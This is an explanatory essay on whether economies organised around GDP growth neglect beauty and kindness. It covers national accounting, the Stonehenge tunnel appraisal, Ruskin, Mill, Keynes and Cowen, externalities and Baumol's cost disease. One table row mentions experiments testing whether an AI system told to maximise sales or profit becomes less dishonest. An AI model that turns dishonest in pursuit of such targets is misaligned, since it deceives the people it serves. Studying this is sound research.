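# Do growth-oriented societies undervalue beauty and morality?

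## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Critics of economic growth have long argued that a society organised around raising output gives too little weight to beauty and kindness, and so ends up richer but uglier or colder than it should be. Some writers infer from this that a distant future shaped by expansion, perhaps driven by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), would be ugly or amoral.

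The best-known statement of the complaint comes from a US presidential campaign. In *Remarks at the University of Kansas, March 18, 1968*, Kennedy (1968) told students that gross national product, a measure closely related to today's GDP, counted cigarette advertising, jails and the destruction of the redwood but left out "the beauty of our poetry" and "our compassion". Reynolds (2016), a former head of the National Trust, a British conservation charity, made a similar charge against British politics in *Politicians fixate on growth, but humans need beauty too*. Reynolds wrote that public decisions now seem to depend only on growth or an economic return, and that politicians hardly ever say the word "beauty".

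A town that needs a new road might have two options. The direct route costs £40 million and runs through a wooded valley where people walk on Sundays. A route around the valley costs £60 million and adds four minutes to every journey. If the council picks the direct route, drivers and deliveries arrive sooner and the town has £20 million to spend on something else, but it loses the valley. Critics say that growth-oriented societies pick the direct route too often. Whether they do depends on what "too often" means and on how the £20 million is spent. A council that spends it on a hospice, for example, has given up beauty for the sake of compassion.

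### Why GDP counts the road and not the view

Economic growth is a sustained rise in the output of goods and services, which economists usually measure by gross domestic product (GDP) per person. A growth-oriented society is one whose main institutions treat higher output as a leading goal and reward those who deliver it. A society can be growth-oriented even if its economy is not growing. Aesthetic goods are things that people value for how they look, sound or feel, such as landscapes, buildings, music and art. Moral goods are compassion, honesty, fairness and the protection of people who cannot pay or bargain for it.

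The System of National Accounts, the international manual for national statisticians, sets the rules for calculating GDP. In the United Nations' draft of the 2025 edition, GDP is the value of producers' output, minus the goods and services they use up in making it, plus taxes less subsidies on products. What counts as output depends on what counts as production, which the manual defines as a process that a person or organisation controls and manages, in which labour and assets turn inputs into goods or services that one party could provide to another. Building a road fits this definition, but a view isn't output because nobody makes it.

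The manual counts the growth of fish in a fish farm as production, but not the growth of fish in the open sea outside any quota. It counts storing water behind a dam, but not rain. A wild forest adds nothing to GDP while it grows but adds to GDP when it is felled, which supports Kennedy's remark about the redwood. The 2025 edition encourages countries to publish net domestic product alongside GDP. Net domestic product subtracts the wear of machines and the depletion of natural resources, so it would reflect the loss of the valley's timber but not the loss of the walk.

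Even so, the £60 million route adds more to GDP than the cheaper road while the work lasts, because construction spending counts as output, at least if the workers and machines would otherwise have been idle. GDP also reflects the view wherever someone pays for it, such as through the takings of a hotel above the valley or the higher rent of a house that overlooks it. Statisticians can also keep separate accounts for what nature provides. *Flows from Environment to Economy*, a guide to ocean accounting, lists the "visual amenity" of coastal seascapes among nature's services and values it through prices.

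GDP's omission of something does not show that a society undervalues it. Parliaments create national parks and towns refuse planning permission without relying on GDP to justify these decisions. The statisticians who compile GDP have never presented it as a measure of how well life is going. Harper (2025), in *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability*, speaking as manager of the manual's revision, described GDP as roughly a summary measure of economic activity. Critics reply that governments treat it as a measure of well-being anyway. A further draft chapter of the manual, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, acknowledges that people widely treat GDP as a sign of national well-being, even though statisticians routinely warn against it.

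Official attempts to measure more than GDP have so far covered morality better than beauty. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators for governments to publish alongside GDP. They include the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, the time people spend on unpaid care, the proportion who report discrimination or harassment, air quality, and biodiversity. No indicator covers the arts or the look of towns or landscapes. The group preferred indicators with agreed methods and regular data, so the omission may reflect the difficulty of measuring beauty more than a low opinion of it. A critic could reply that beauty is neglected precisely because it is hard to measure.

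### Growth, markets, competition and wealth

Writers on both sides of the argument conflate four things that often occur together: growth, markets, competition and wealth. Growth is the change in output per person from one year to the next. The Soviet Union grew fast in the 1930s with central planning in place of most markets. Markets are a way of deciding who gets what through voluntary exchange at a price, and people traded in them for centuries while output per person barely rose. Competition is rivalry in which one party's success threatens another's position or survival. Firms, armies and plant species all compete, so competition doesn't require markets. Wealth is the level of income and property people already have. Japan in recent decades has been rich and has grown slowly, while many poor countries have grown quickly.

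In the road example, these four can push in different directions. Wealth favours the valley, because a rich town can more easily afford the extra £20 million. A council whose voters judge it on jobs and business rates will lean towards the direct route. Competition between contractors lowers the price of both roads, but it also puts a bidder at a disadvantage for facing the bridges in stone when the tender does not require it. A market might even save the valley, if a landowner could charge walkers for entry and they would pay more than the shortcut is worth. So a result about one of the four does not carry over to the others. For example, a laboratory experiment in which students buy and sell things may reveal something about markets, but it involves no growth.

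### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that a society gives up a little beauty or kindness to get a little more output. It builds a road through a valley, or a care home cuts each resident's time with a nurse from fifteen minutes to ten. This can happen without any change in people's character. Some choices clearly involve such a trade-off, but others don't. A cleaner power station, for example, can raise output and improve the air at the same time. Critics of growth-oriented societies therefore have to show that these societies regularly choose wrongly when the trade-off is real.

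A stronger version holds that over generations the pursuit of growth changes what people care about. On this view, children who grow up beside the road do not miss the valley, and people whose work rewards speed come to admire it. Kennedy suggested something similar when he said that Americans had "surrendered personal excellence and community values in the mere accumulation of material things". Reynolds argues from history that people in earlier centuries spoke of beauty confidently, even in legislation, while their successors seem embarrassed by the word. But her history also fits the opposite explanation, that growth may have destroyed some beauty and taught people to prize the rest. The campaigners she admires, from Wordsworth to Ruskin and the founders of the National Trust, came from the first country to industrialise, and by her own account villas, mines and railways prompted their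 campaigns.

The most sweeping version, the selection argument, concerns the very long run. It holds that competition eliminates traits that hinder survival or expansion, however much people value them. Towns that preserve their valleys, for example, would lose people and money to towns that don't, until only the second kind remained. Unlike the other two versions, this one doesn't require anyone to undervalue anything, because the valleys would disappear even if everyone loved them as much as ever.

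Each version of the claim can be true even if the others are false. A person can think that councils build too many ugly roads and also think that prosperity makes people gentler, or that competition between societies is too weak to eliminate art.

### What "undervalue" means

To undervalue something is to give it less weight than some benchmark requires, and disputes about growth often depend on an unstated disagreement about which benchmark to use. The benchmark that requires the fewest assumptions from the critic is people's own considered preferences, meaning what they would choose on reflection if they were actually given the choice. A society can fall short of this benchmark even if nobody's values are mistaken. For example, when a council and a contractor agree to develop a valley, the people who walk there may lose it without having any say in the deal. Economists call this kind of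 loss an externality. A stricter benchmark is what the same people would want if they were better informed. The strictest is a standard independent of preference, by which a landscape or an act of mercy has worth whether or not anyone cares about it.

The estimated return on a public project can depend heavily on whether heritage is counted. The British government planned to put the A303, a main road to the south-west of England, into a 3.3-kilometre tunnel where it passes close to Stonehenge, at a cost of £1.5 billion to £2.4 billion. According to *Improving the A303 between Amesbury and Berwick Down* (2019), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, the standard method for appraising roads gave 31p of benefit for every £1 spent. When Highways England, the state-owned road company, added £955 million for cultural heritage, the return rose to £1.15.

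Heritage made up 73% of the benefits in that second calculation, so faster journeys and everything else came to only about £350 million. By the same figures, if the heritage sum was too high by around a fifth, the scheme would cost more than it was worth. But a growth-minded ministry had, unusually, put a price on the setting of a monument, and without it the scheme's costs would have exceeded its benefits.

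The heritage sum came from a survey, so it is a test by people's own preferences. Interviewers asked how much extra tax people would hypothetically pay for a project that removed the sight and sound of the road from the stones. Planning examiners later concluded that the tunnel scheme would permanently and irreversibly harm the World Heritage Site. In *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin*, a talk on the website of the Stonehenge Alliance campaign, Goodwin argues that this finding changes what the survey answers mean, whether or not the examiners were right. Respondents had valued an improvement without knowing that experts would judge the scheme to be damaging. Had they known, they might have offered less, or nothing. The examiners applied something closer to the independent standard, since they asked how the scheme would affect the site's integrity and authenticity rather than what taxpayers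 would pay for it.

The government cancelled the tunnel in July 2024 for lack of money and withdrew its planning consent in March 2026. The Department for Transport's *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023* (2026) reports 236 responses to the proposal to withdraw consent, 181 in favour and 49 against. The respondents are not a representative sample of the public, but both sides appealed to the landscape. Supporters said that withdrawing consent spared Stonehenge, and objectors said that the tunnel would have restored its tranquillity. The same decision to save money can therefore be seen as neglecting beauty or as protecting it by chance, depending on the benchmark.

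Preferences are a weaker guide to moral goods. How much people will pay depends on how much they have, and compassion extends to some who cannot pay or answer a survey, such as infants, animals and people not yet born. A society of callous people could satisfy every member's considered preferences and still be callous. To condemn it, a critic would need a standard that doesn't depend on preferences, and would have to defend that standard.

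The generational version of the claim is also hard to test. If growth changes what people care about, those who grow up with the road may sincerely approve of it, and a survey would show no problem. Surveys can't settle whether the grandparents' preferences or the grandchildren's are the proper benchmark, so someone has to make that judgment.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine health, income and other goods into one index. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes three ways of choosing the weights on ethical or conceptual grounds. Analysts can derive them from people's preferences, though these are hard to elicit. They can ask experts or the public to deliberate, but the result depends on the framing and on who takes part. Or they can fix the weights in advance, as the Human Development Index does by weighting its dimensions equally, which the group calls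 "essentially arbitrary". The group's members could not agree on a single headline index.

An absolute decline is also different from relative neglect. Suppose a town's income doubles while its spending on parks rises by half. The town has more park than before, but parks take a smaller share of its income. Whether it neglects them depends on how much of the new income its people wanted to spend that way. An absolute loss can also occur without neglect. A poor country may clear a lovely forest to grow food and be right to do so by any of the three benchmarks. The expert group charts a rise in income in Eastern Africa from $509 to $846 per person alongside a fall in an index of intact biodiversity from 73% to 68%. This absolute decline does not establish that growth caused the loss, or that the people concerned would have chosen otherwise. Reynolds claims both that the countryside is in a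 worse state than when the conservation movement began and that politicians care only about growth, but either claim could be true without the other.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most studies address only one of growth, markets, competition and wealth, and only one version of the claim, so their limits matter as much as their results.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
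|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Which benchmark makes sense, and whether a conclusion follows from it | How any actual society behaves |
| Economic models | How neglect could arise even among people who care about beauty and kindness | How large the neglect is |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether a market or a contest changes conduct within an hour or so | Whether decades of growth change character |
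| Comparisons between societies | Whether richer or more market-based societies are kinder or more trusting | Which causes which, unless something separates the two |
| Prices and polls | How much people will pay for beauty, and what they say they want | What they would want if better informed, or what has worth regardless |
| History of building | Whether the look of towns changed as incomes rose | Whether growth, taste, technology or law changed it |
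| Theories of long-run competition | Under what conditions competition removes art or compassion | Whether those conditions will hold |
| Experiments with AI systems | Whether a system told to maximise sales or profit becomes less honest | What a whole economy of such systems would value |

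## The philosophical case against growth and the case for it

Writers have argued since the eighteenth century about how commerce affects the people who live by it. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, sorted their answers into three main camps. The first held that markets civilise people, because traders who cheat soon lose their customers. The second held that markets destroy the honesty and restraint on which trade itself depends. The third complained that markets were too weak to displace the older order of lords and inherited rank.

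The economist Hirschman was classifying views of markets, so his categories fit writers on growth only loosely. They still help separate the complaint that growth makes people worse from the complaint that it continues after its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Growth as a destroyer

In *Unto This Last*, four essays from 1860, the Victorian art critic John Ruskin argued that a country can produce more without becoming richer. He held that a thing is valuable only if it helps people to live well and its owner can use it well, whatever people think of it or pay for it. Because manufacturers will make whatever sells, even if it is harmful, output can rise while wealth in this sense falls. Ruskin observed that a labourer earns the same for growing a peach as for forging a bombshell, but it matters greatly to him which one later reaches his home. He concluded that the richest country is the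 one with the most "noble and happy human beings".

Beauty matters in Ruskin's argument because his idea of life includes the powers of love, joy and admiration. He imagined England turning into a single manufacturing town, where people would live diminished lives amid noise and darkness. His standard of value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so somebody has to judge what meets it. Ruskin wanted superior people to guide their inferiors, and sometimes to compel them. His own judgments are hard to predict. For example, he thought that cutting jewels was mostly wasted labour and probably harmful, though other lovers of beauty would defend it.

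One of Ruskin's claims does not depend on a special standard of value. He wrote that in a society governed only by supply and demand, the people who get rich are generally hard-working and methodical, but also covetous, unimaginative and insensitive. He said the imaginative and merciful stay poor, along with the idle and foolish. If he was right, markets would give control of valleys to the people least likely to enjoy them. He gave no evidence for this claim, but researchers could look for some.

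The economist E. J. Mishan reached a similar conclusion without relying on Ruskin's idea of value. In *The costs of economic growth*, Mishan (1967) argued that official figures for real income can rise while human welfare falls. Those figures do not include aircraft noise or the loss of a view. In a magazine article of the same year, *The rights of man and the rape of his environment*, Mishan took the dispute over Stansted airport, near London, as a sign of how little protection people have from the side effects of material progress.

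His remedy was a set of "amenity rights", which a review of the book on the blog Earthbound Report (2008) describes as a common claim to things like silence, air and water. An airline that wanted to fly over a village would then need the villagers' agreement. Even a village too poor to outbid the airline for silence could refuse to sell it. This is a case against harming bystanders more than against growth, since a country that enforced amenity rights might keep growing with quieter aircraft. And even if income and welfare can diverge, they may not have done so.

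The sociologist Daniel Bell was more worried about what prosperity does to character. Hirschman places Bell's *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976) in a family of arguments that he calls the dolce vita scenario. In this scenario, capitalism needs people who save and live frugally, but the wealth their saving creates weakens the taste for frugality. People then want their pleasures now, and growth stops. Hirschman found this unconvincing, partly because moralists had long told the same story about the fall of Rome, where historians no longer believe it. The scenario also makes growth depend on personal saving and ignores saving by companies, new technology and the skill of entrepreneurs. Bell's fear is nearly the opposite of Ruskin's, since an end to growth would also end the building of roads through valleys.

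Hirschman also recounts a subtler version of the argument that concerns beauty directly. In the 1940s the philosopher Max Horkheimer argued that people in a society run on self-interest use reason to get what they want but no longer to judge whether it is worth wanting. On this view, people still value freedom, humanity and even the "enjoyment of a flower" because of ideas they inherited from an earlier age and can no longer justify. The economist Fred Hirsch made a similar argument about trust and truthfulness in 1976. But Hirschman points out that these fears flourished in the troubled 1930s and 1940s, faded during the long post-war boom and returned in the 1970s, so they may partly reflect the mood of the time.

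Samuel Alexander belongs to the degrowth movement, whose members want rich countries to deliberately produce and consume less. He argues in *Art Against Empire* that taste drives much of this consumption. People replace clothes that still keep them warm, build houses larger than they need and reject blemished fruit. Their taste depends on the stories they have learned about what makes a life successful. He thinks output already exceeds what the planet can bear, so he wants people to admire mended clothes, small houses and vegetable beds in place of lawns. He expects they would come to see a wind farm as "a vista of supreme beauty".

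Alexander's society need not be drab, but if people can learn to find a wind farm lovely, they can also learn to love a motorway. A critic who plans to retrain people's taste can't easily use their present taste as evidence against growth. Alexander admits that most people in rich countries show little sign of feeling any need to move beyond consumer capitalism. He thinks affluence has limited their imagination, but a defender of growth could say that they are satisfied.

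### Growth as a temporary stage

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both accepted the pursuit of wealth as a stage that society would outgrow. Mill wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that he thought the "stationary state", in which capital and population stop growing, would be a considerable improvement on the life around him, though earlier economists had dreaded it.

John Stuart Mill argued that in the most advanced countries, more production mostly allows people who are already rich to buy things that give little pleasure except as signs of wealth. He thought these countries needed a better distribution of wealth and slower population growth. More wealth and more people would also leave less solitude amid natural beauty, which he called "the cradle of thoughts and aspirations". Farmers would plough every flowery waste and root out every spare hedge to support "a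 larger, but not a better or a happier population". A society without economic growth could still improve its morals and its "Art of Living", and would be more likely to once people stopped worrying about getting ahead.

Mill made exceptions for poor countries, which still needed more output, and for national defence, which required a country not to fall far behind its neighbours. The defence exception is large because a country may be unable to safely stop growing unless its rivals stop too. His passage on beauty is mainly about population. A country with a stable population can raise output per person without ploughing up more land, so Mill's concern about losing hedgerows is a weaker objection to growth as economists now measure it.

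Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, treated the pursuit of wealth as a temporary stage. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise between four and eight times within a century. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs that they feel only because they want to be superior. Once people had met the first kind, they would turn to other purposes, and love of money for its own sake would look like "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Until then, he wrote, "foul is useful and fair is not", and people would have to go on honouring avarice for at least another hundred years. Keynes therefore accepted that a growth-oriented society gets its morals wrong, but thought the error was worth making because it would lead people out of poverty.

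The hundred years covered by Keynes's forecast end in 2030. In *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren reloaded*, Sarracino and Slater (2025) find that he was largely right about growth but wrong about leisure and values. The 15-hour week he imagined has not arrived, and people still care a great deal about material things. Sarracino and Slater suggest that people now work partly to buy private substitutes, such as air filters and security systems, for shared goods that growth has damaged. They also say that Keynes dismissed the effect of people comparing themselves with others. This is a little unfair, because he wrote that the desire for superiority might be insatiable, but he underestimated how much effort people would keep putting into satisfying it.

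Mill's and Keynes's arguments both depend on markets not destroying better values during the scramble for money, so that people can return to them afterwards. Mill said that the scramble was "not necessarily destructive of the higher aspirations", and Keynes expected a return to "traditional virtue". If Horkheimer was right, little of those values might be left by the time everyone was rich.

### Growth as a civiliser

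The oldest defence of commerce is moral. Hirschman quotes Montesquieu's mid-eighteenth-century rule that manners are gentle wherever there is commerce. A merchants' handbook first published in 1704 explained that a trader who depends on credit becomes honest and prudent, or at least takes care to appear so. The sociologist Georg Simmel later added that competition makes sellers study their customers' wishes with an attention that otherwise only love produces.

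Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, has revived this defence. *Putting Morals into Economics* (Kanitsar, 2023) cites her 2006 book on the bourgeois virtues for the view that market economies encourage honesty, integrity and civility. The traditional argument is that trade rewards trustworthy people, so traders practise honesty until it becomes a habit, and their society grows more honest as a result. The step from practice to habit is doubtful, because a merchant who is honest to protect his reputation may cheat when nobody can find out. The argument also barely addresses compassion for people who have nothing to trade.

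Hirschman notes that the ideal market of economic theory, with many anonymous buyers and sellers who never bargain, leaves no room for people to get to know one another. Trade builds trust when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, so fiercer and more anonymous competition could weaken this effect. Hirschman thought markets build up and wear down moral habits at the same time, so whether a society gains or loses on balance depends on its circumstances.

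The economist Tyler Cowen argues for growth itself in *The Case for the Longer Term*, a summary of his book *Stubborn Attachments* written for a 2019 exchange in *Cato Unbound*, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine. He thinks a society should have two fixed commitments, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. But nearly everyone would be better off in a much richer society, as Denmark is today compared with 1930. Small differences in growth rates eventually produce such gaps. After about 55 years, growing two percentage points faster each year makes income three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen also thinks future well-being matters as much as present well-being. He concludes that society should maximise sustainable growth without violating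 human rights.

Cowen writes that truth, beauty and justice can matter beyond what people prefer, a view closer to Ruskin's than the rest of his argument is. His idea of wealth includes leisure and a healthy environment. He also believes that growth serves the other values, because richer societies produce more creativity and give more people access to it, and their workplaces tend to be kinder and more tolerant. The economist Benjamin Friedman has gathered historical evidence for a related claim about growth and tolerance.

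Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College objected that our grandchildren will probably be much richer than us anyway, and asked why we should give up other things to make them richer still. His examples were community colleges and the minimum wage, but the point is stronger for landscapes, since rich grandchildren can't rebuild a valley as easily as they can build a college. Keynes had mocked a similar attitude in the man who loves his cat's kittens' kittens instead of his cat, and so never enjoys anything now. Cowen can reply that each generation enjoys the growth that earlier ones produced.

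The economist Eli Dourado went further and argued that growth is itself beautiful. *Economic Growth Isn’t Just Ethical. It’s Sublime*, published in Cato Unbound, describes how sunlight on a rock led to life, then language, farming and industry, each arriving faster than the last. Dourado openly wants to persuade people to admire growth. He argues that people smuggle their aesthetic tastes into their ethics, so if more of them admired growth, they would support it and there would be more of it. Alexander hopes to use art in the same way to build opposition to growth.

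A walker who has lost a valley gets little from the grandeur of economic history. Dourado also finds drama in wars and heartbreaks, so something can be sublime in his sense without being good. His policy suggestions bear more directly on moral goods. He favours letting many more people from poor countries work in rich ones, which could help them greatly, but he also wants less spending on "showing that we care". He cites health-insurance experiments in which people used more medical care without clearly becoming healthier. If he is right, society could cut such spending and lose only the appearance of compassion.

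### Why love Vermeer?

In the same exchange, the philosopher Agnes Callard questioned whether admiring growth would produce more of it. In her Cato Unbound post, *Utilitarianism as an Esoteric Doctrine*, she named Socrates, Vermeer and Newton among the greatest contributors to growth and observed that such people were not notably interested in it. Cowen agreed that people with other motives may do more for human welfare than those who aim at it. But he doubted that Vermeer had contributed so much, and suggested that Rubens, a more prolific painter and a diplomat, might have done more.

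In *Two Ways to Value Human Life*, Cowen asked, "Why love Vermeer?" He answered that many choices, including aesthetic ones, are between paths with the same expected growth, and that critics and art historians can address those choices. He added that Vermeer may still be boosting growth in Delft, the painter's home town.

This works when two plans are tied on growth. Suppose Delft has two plans, each expected to raise incomes by 2% a year, and only one keeps the canals. Growth gives no reason to prefer either plan, so the city can choose on the basis of beauty. Ties may be common because, as Cowen stresses, economists can rarely predict a plan's effect on growth. But his answer misses Callard's point, which was about the motives that produce growth, not whether a supporter of growth may enjoy art.

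Now suppose that filling in the canals would raise growth to 2.1%. After a century, Delft would be about 10% richer than if it had kept them. According to the Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen's rule is to always choose the path that is consistently higher, so Delft would have to fill them in. It would have to do so even if growth rose only to 2.01%, which would make the town just 1% richer after a century. Under this rule, beauty can break a tie but can never outweigh growth, which is a strange result for someone who thinks beauty matters in its own right. The rule also goes beyond Cowen's argument, which rests on the benefits of being much richer.

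Cowen could reply that losing the canals would reduce wealth. The same reviewer notes that Cowen's idea of sustainability includes environmental amenities. But then someone has to decide how much the canals are worth, which is what the two sides disagree about. Broadening the definition of wealth also makes "maximise growth" less distinct from "do whatever is best".

Rights might protect Delft's canals more firmly. Cowen treats rights as absolute but leaves their scope open, so a follower of Mishan could add a right to quiet or to a familiar landscape and let growth proceed within those limits. Cowen's concern for the distant future could also help protect the canals, because filling them in permanently would deprive every later generation of them, and he thinks those losses matter as much as losses today. Neither argument guarantees that beauty will take priority over growth, but both give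 it more weight than it would have as a tie-breaker.

Compassion raises the same problem. Cowen would spend less on the elderly and more on the young, partly because he thinks a new life makes up for some of the value of a lost one. Callard answered that a new child is no substitute for a dead relative. She proposed that governments ask how much medical care they owe each person, without comparing the worth of lives. Similarly, as a teacher, she owes every student comments on an outline but not on a full draft. A council could also ask how much green space it owes each resident, without putting a price on the valley.

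### Which premises evidence could overturn

Each of these arguments combines a value judgement with at least one factual claim. Evidence can count against the factual claims but can't by itself refute the value judgements.

| Writer | Judgement of value | Claim of fact | What would count against the claim of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruskin | Worth does not depend on opinion | Markets make insensitive people rich | Rich people who are as kind and imaginative as others |
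| Mishan | Everyone has a claim to quiet and clean air | Side effects can outweigh the gains from growth | Welfare that rises with income even after counting side effects |
| Bell | Self-restraint is worth keeping | Wealth erodes the thrift that growth needs | Rich societies that keep investing and growing |
| Alexander | Waste is wrong on a damaged planet | Art can teach people to prefer simpler lives | Tastes that barely respond to art |
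| Mill | A good life needs solitude and natural beauty | In rich countries, more output adds little to happiness | Large gains in happiness from further growth |
| Keynes | Loving money for its own sake is a vice | The vice fades once people have enough | Rich people who still pursue money for its own sake |
| McCloskey | Honesty and civility are virtues | Markets encourage them | Market experience that makes people less honest |
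| Cowen | Future well-being counts fully | Growth brings more creativity and kinder conduct | Growing societies that become crueller or less creative |
| Dourado | Growth is beautiful | Admiring growth produces more of it | Growth that comes mainly from people with other aims |

Many of the value judgements are compatible. A person could believe that solitude matters, that avarice is a vice and that future people count as much as people alive today, and still not know whether to favour growth. The sharpest disagreement about values is over how much priority growth should have, since Cowen lets it override everything except rights and Ruskin gives it no special standing. The factual claims conflict more directly. Ruskin and McCloskey can't both be right about the main effect of markets on character, and Mill and Cowen disagree about whether rich countries gain much from becoming richer.

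## Economic models of how a growing economy could neglect beauty and kindness

Economists have described several ways a society could neglect beauty or kindness even if everyone in it cared about both. Ruskin, by contrast, thought the people who get rich in markets are mostly insensitive to beauty. Most of the economic work takes people's own preferences as the benchmark. By that standard, a society neglects something when its members go without it even though together they would pay more than it costs.

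Suppose the owner of a plot is building a house to sell. A beautiful façade would cost £60,000 more than a plain one and add £40,000 to the sale price. The neighbours, who would see it every day, value it at £50,000. The beautiful façade is worth £90,000 in all, £30,000 more than it costs. But the owner would lose £20,000 by adding it, so the owner builds a plain one.

### Benefits the owner cannot charge for

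The neighbours' £50,000 is an externality, because they are not party to the sale. The façade is also a public good: people can enjoy it without paying and without leaving less for others. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou distinguished an investment's return to the investor from its return to society. Private parks improve the air for people outside the railings, and a lamp at a front door also lights the street. Conversely, someone who builds a factory in a residential area spoils the neighbouring plots without paying for the damage.

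Suppose every owner on the street faces the same choice, and each gets £50,000 of enjoyment from the other façades. If they all build beautiful façades, each spends £60,000 and receives £90,000 in value. But each would do better by putting up a plain front and enjoying everyone else's, so nobody builds a beautiful one. Pigou compared expecting a well-planned town from isolated speculators to expecting a good picture from artists who each painted one square inch.

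The neighbours could offer the owner money. If there are 25 of them and each values the façade at £2,000, £800 from each would cover the owner's loss. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that people would strike such bargains if bargaining were free. Economists later turned this into a theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, rational people who can transact at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

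Real bargaining is expensive. Somebody has to find the neighbours, negotiate with them, draw up a contract and check that the owner keeps to it. Each neighbour also has a reason to let the other 24 pay. If this costs more than £30,000, the street is better off with the plain front. Coase counted doing nothing among the reasonable responses to an externality, so he would not have called every plain front a mistake.

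The neighbours' wealth also affects what gets built. Suppose the owner would save £20,000 by building a plain wall instead of a handsome one. Poor neighbours might want £50,000 to put up with the plain wall but be able to offer only £15,000 for the handsome one. If the law lets the owner build anything, their offer is too low and the owner builds the plain wall. If the law gives the neighbours a right to a handsome street, buying them out would cost more than the owner would save, so the owner builds the handsome wall. Medema's fuller statement of the theorem therefore predicts the same outcome under either law only if wealth does not limit how people express what they value. Mishan's amenity rights would help the poor neighbours for this reason.

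Pigou himself proposed subsidies, taxes and planning control. A grant of a little over £20,000 would persuade the owner to build. But the council has to guess how much the owner needs and how much the neighbours benefit, and owners who would have built anyway will also apply. A rule requiring handsome fronts avoids the grants, but on a back lane where the neighbours' enjoyment is worth only £10,000, it would force an owner to spend £60,000 on something worth £50,000 in total. Coase warned that general rules apply to cases they do not suit, and that the officials who make them are fallible and under political pressure.

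Coase also noted that someone who owns several adjoining properties will consider how each affects the others. A landlord who owned the whole street could recover the neighbours' £50,000 in higher rents, and so would build. But if £35,000 of that benefit went to passers-by, who pay no rent, the landlord would count only £55,000 in benefits and choose the plain front. A landlord who owned a whole district would capture more of the benefit, but would face less competition and have a larger organisation to run.

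### What happens when incomes double

The street could have this problem whether it was rich or poor. Suppose everyone's income doubles. How much more people will pay for the façade depends on their income elasticity of willingness to pay, written *e*. When *e* is 1, willingness to pay doubles along with income. More generally, it rises by a factor of 2^*e*. If the façade still costs £60,000, the owner builds when

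40,000 × 2^*e* ≥ 60,000

This requires 2^*e* to be at least 1.5, so *e* must be at least about 0.58. If the cost doubles to £120,000, 2^*e* must be at least 3, so *e* must be at least about 1.58.

The neighbours' enjoyment also grows, assuming their elasticity is the same, which affects whether the façade is worth building at all.

| Income elasticity | Value to the owner | Value to everyone | Façade still costs £60,000 | Façade now costs £120,000 |
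|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40,000 | £90,000 | Worth building, but the owner does not | Not worth building |
| 0.5 | £57,000 | £127,000 | Worth building, but the owner does not | Worth building, but the owner does not |
| 1 | £80,000 | £180,000 | Owner builds | Worth building, but the owner does not |
| 1.6 | £121,000 | £273,000 | Owner builds | Owner builds |

Neglect can therefore exist at any income. Growth closes the gap if willingness to pay rises faster than cost, and widens it if cost rises faster. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) pooled surveys about the benefits of nature in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* and put the elasticity for natural beauty at 0.63, just above the lower threshold and far below the higher one. If a similar elasticity applied to façades and their cost doubled, the owner's shortfall would grow from £20,000 to about £58,000,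 and the council would have to nearly triple its grant.

Nobody can make another valley, so a valley's value relative to other goods tends to rise as those goods become more plentiful. In the model that Drupp and colleagues use, the yearly rise equals the elasticity multiplied by the difference between the growth rates of market goods and of the natural good. If market goods grow at 2% a year, the valley doesn't change and the elasticity is 0.6, the valley's relative value rises by 1.2% a year and doubles in just under sixty years. A road planner still using today's figure at that point would count the valley at half its worth. According to Drupp and colleagues, official guidelines on appraising projects rarely correct for this.

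### Why handwork becomes more expensive

A hand-carved façade becomes more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive, an effect economists call the cost disease. Suppose the façade takes 2,000 hours of carving at £30 an hour, or £60,000. Baumol and Bowen (1966) reported in *Performing Arts* that output per hour in the economy as a whole had risen by roughly 2% a year for half a century. If wages keep pace, they double in about 35 years. A factory worker then earns £60 an hour but also makes twice as many panels, so each panel costs the same as before. Carvers must also earn £60, or they would leave for the factories, but the façade still takes 2,000 hours, so its cost doubles to £120,000.

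*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) uses a two-sector model to show how craft work becomes more expensive as manufacturing becomes more productive. Output per hour stays at *a* in the craft sector, while in manufacturing it starts at *b* and grows at a rate *r*. Wages in both sectors start at *W* and rise with manufacturing productivity. After *t* years, a unit of craft costs *W* exp(*rt*)/*a*, which rises without limit, while a manufactured unit still costs *W*/*b*. Baumol's extreme case was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour however advanced the economy is. Teaching and medical care have a similar problem, because much of what people pay for is the teacher's or doctor's time.

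Baumol thought many such activities would decline and perhaps vanish. He pointed to fine pottery, theatres and stately homes, which were becoming too expensive to run even for the wealthy. But his equations allow a milder outcome. If people keep spending the same share of their income on craft, and the workforce is stable, the same number of carvers produce as many façades as before while the output of factory goods grows.

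The cost disease alone does not amount to neglect either. The façade takes 2,000 hours of work both before and after growth, so a society that could afford it when it was poorer still can. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*, wrote that growth brings both the disease and the means of dealing with it, and that recordings, film and the internet had made the arts more widely available than ever. People who buy less carving because other things have become cheaper may be getting what they prefer. The problem arises when the cost disease is combined with an externality, because the owner bears the whole increase in cost but still cannot charge the neighbours. Machine carving could have the opposite effect, since at £30,000 the façade would pay for itself at the original incomes. Historians would have to determine whether labour costs explain why buildings lost their ornament.

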